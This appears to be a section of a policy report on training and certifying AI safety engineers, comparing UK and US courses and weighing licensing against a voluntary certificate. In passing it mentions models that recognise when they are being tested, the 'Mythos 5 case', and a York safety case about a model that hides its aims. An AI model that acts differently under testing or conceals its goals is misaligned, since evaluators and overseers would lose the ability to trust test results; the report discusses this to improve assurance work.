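| Adelard, a company course | People who adopt, oversee or assure AI | One day online | £900 |
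| York, doctoral training in safe AI | Graduates in computing, law, philosophy and other subjects | A full doctorate | Funded, with £20,780 a year for living costs |

USC's *Artificial Intelligence System Safety (AISYS)*, which next runs in February 2027, covers machine learning, agents and autonomous vehicles, then hazard analysis and tests for language models. It aims to show that AI is "just another tool" among software functions. This framing helps safety engineers see that their existing skills still apply, but it could make them too relaxed about models that recognise when they are being tested. A lecturer could correct this by adding the Mythos 5 case.

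The University of York's *AI and Autonomous Systems Safety (AISS)* can count towards a postgraduate award. It is one of several modules in York's *Short courses in systems safety engineering*, which also cover safety cases, human factors and security. The university also offers tailored training for regulators and policymakers. In Adelard's one-day course, participants discuss the same fictional system throughout. One day is enough to learn which questions to ask a supplier, but not to carry out a full hazard analysis.

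York's doctoral centre, SAINTS, goes much deeper. Applicants don't need a computing degree, and University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* offers a programming bootcamp to those who need one. Students also spend time working with some of the centre's more than thirty partners, which include the air traffic control company NATS. In University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, NATS says it values the focus on assurance because its own systems need approval and continual assessment. At least some of the centre's research deals directly with alignment, since Feakins and colleagues work there and their example safety case covers a model that hides its aims.

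A second British centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London, has a narrower technical focus. Its *Training the next generation of experts* describes a doctorate based on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. These methods make it easier to prove that a system meets a requirement, but they are harder to apply to large language models.

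The USC course teaches AI to people who already know safety engineering. Alignment students need to learn safety engineering instead, and the cheapest way to teach it is to share a module with an engineering department. In each class, students could work in pairs, with an engineering student asking how the system could fail and an alignment student asking whether the evidence about the model can be trusted.

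### Should AI safety engineers need a licence?

Britain has begun to consider certifying people who check AI systems. In September 2025, the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which promises to support a consortium that will work towards an AI assurance profession. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry considered certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. The ministry chose to start with individuals and voluntary standards. ICAEW, an accountants' institute, reports that the main drawback of accrediting firms is that technical standards are still few and narrow.

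BCS, the British professional body for computing, supports certification and expects the consortium to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework. It cites an estimate that AI assurance employed about 12,500 people in Britain in 2024, so certification could affect many people. Professional bodies also have an interest in certification, because it tends to bring them members and fees.

The accreditation service UKAS is preparing to accredit bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Certification would show that a company has a system for managing its AI, but not that a particular model is safe or a particular engineer is competent.

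Unlike a certificate, a licence is legally required to do the job. Licensing would need a clearly defined job, an exam that predicts how well people do it, and a body that can withdraw the licence. Licence holders would also need legal protection if they refused to approve something their employer wanted. Without that protection, a licence could make it easier to blame an individual for a company's decision. Leveson also warns against blaming individuals, arguing that an operator's error is a product of their working environment.

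None of these conditions exists yet for "AI safety engineer", a title that could cover anyone from an interpretability researcher to someone who installs purchasing agents. Licensing rules could also preserve current mistakes. If examiners had written a question about the test incidents in August 2026, they might have accepted "operational failure" as a complete answer. A syllabus could favour the methods of whichever companies helped write it, and exclude researchers from other fields who might have better ideas.

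This report therefore recommends against licensing research. It proposes starting with a voluntary certificate for the job of approving tests of powerful models with reduced safeguards. Candidates would analyse an unfamiliar test environment, find planted faults in it and decide during a live drill when to stop the test. The certificate would last one year, and each renewal would use incidents from the previous year. If certified people caught more faults than others with similar experience, a government would have good grounds to make the certificate compulsory for that job.
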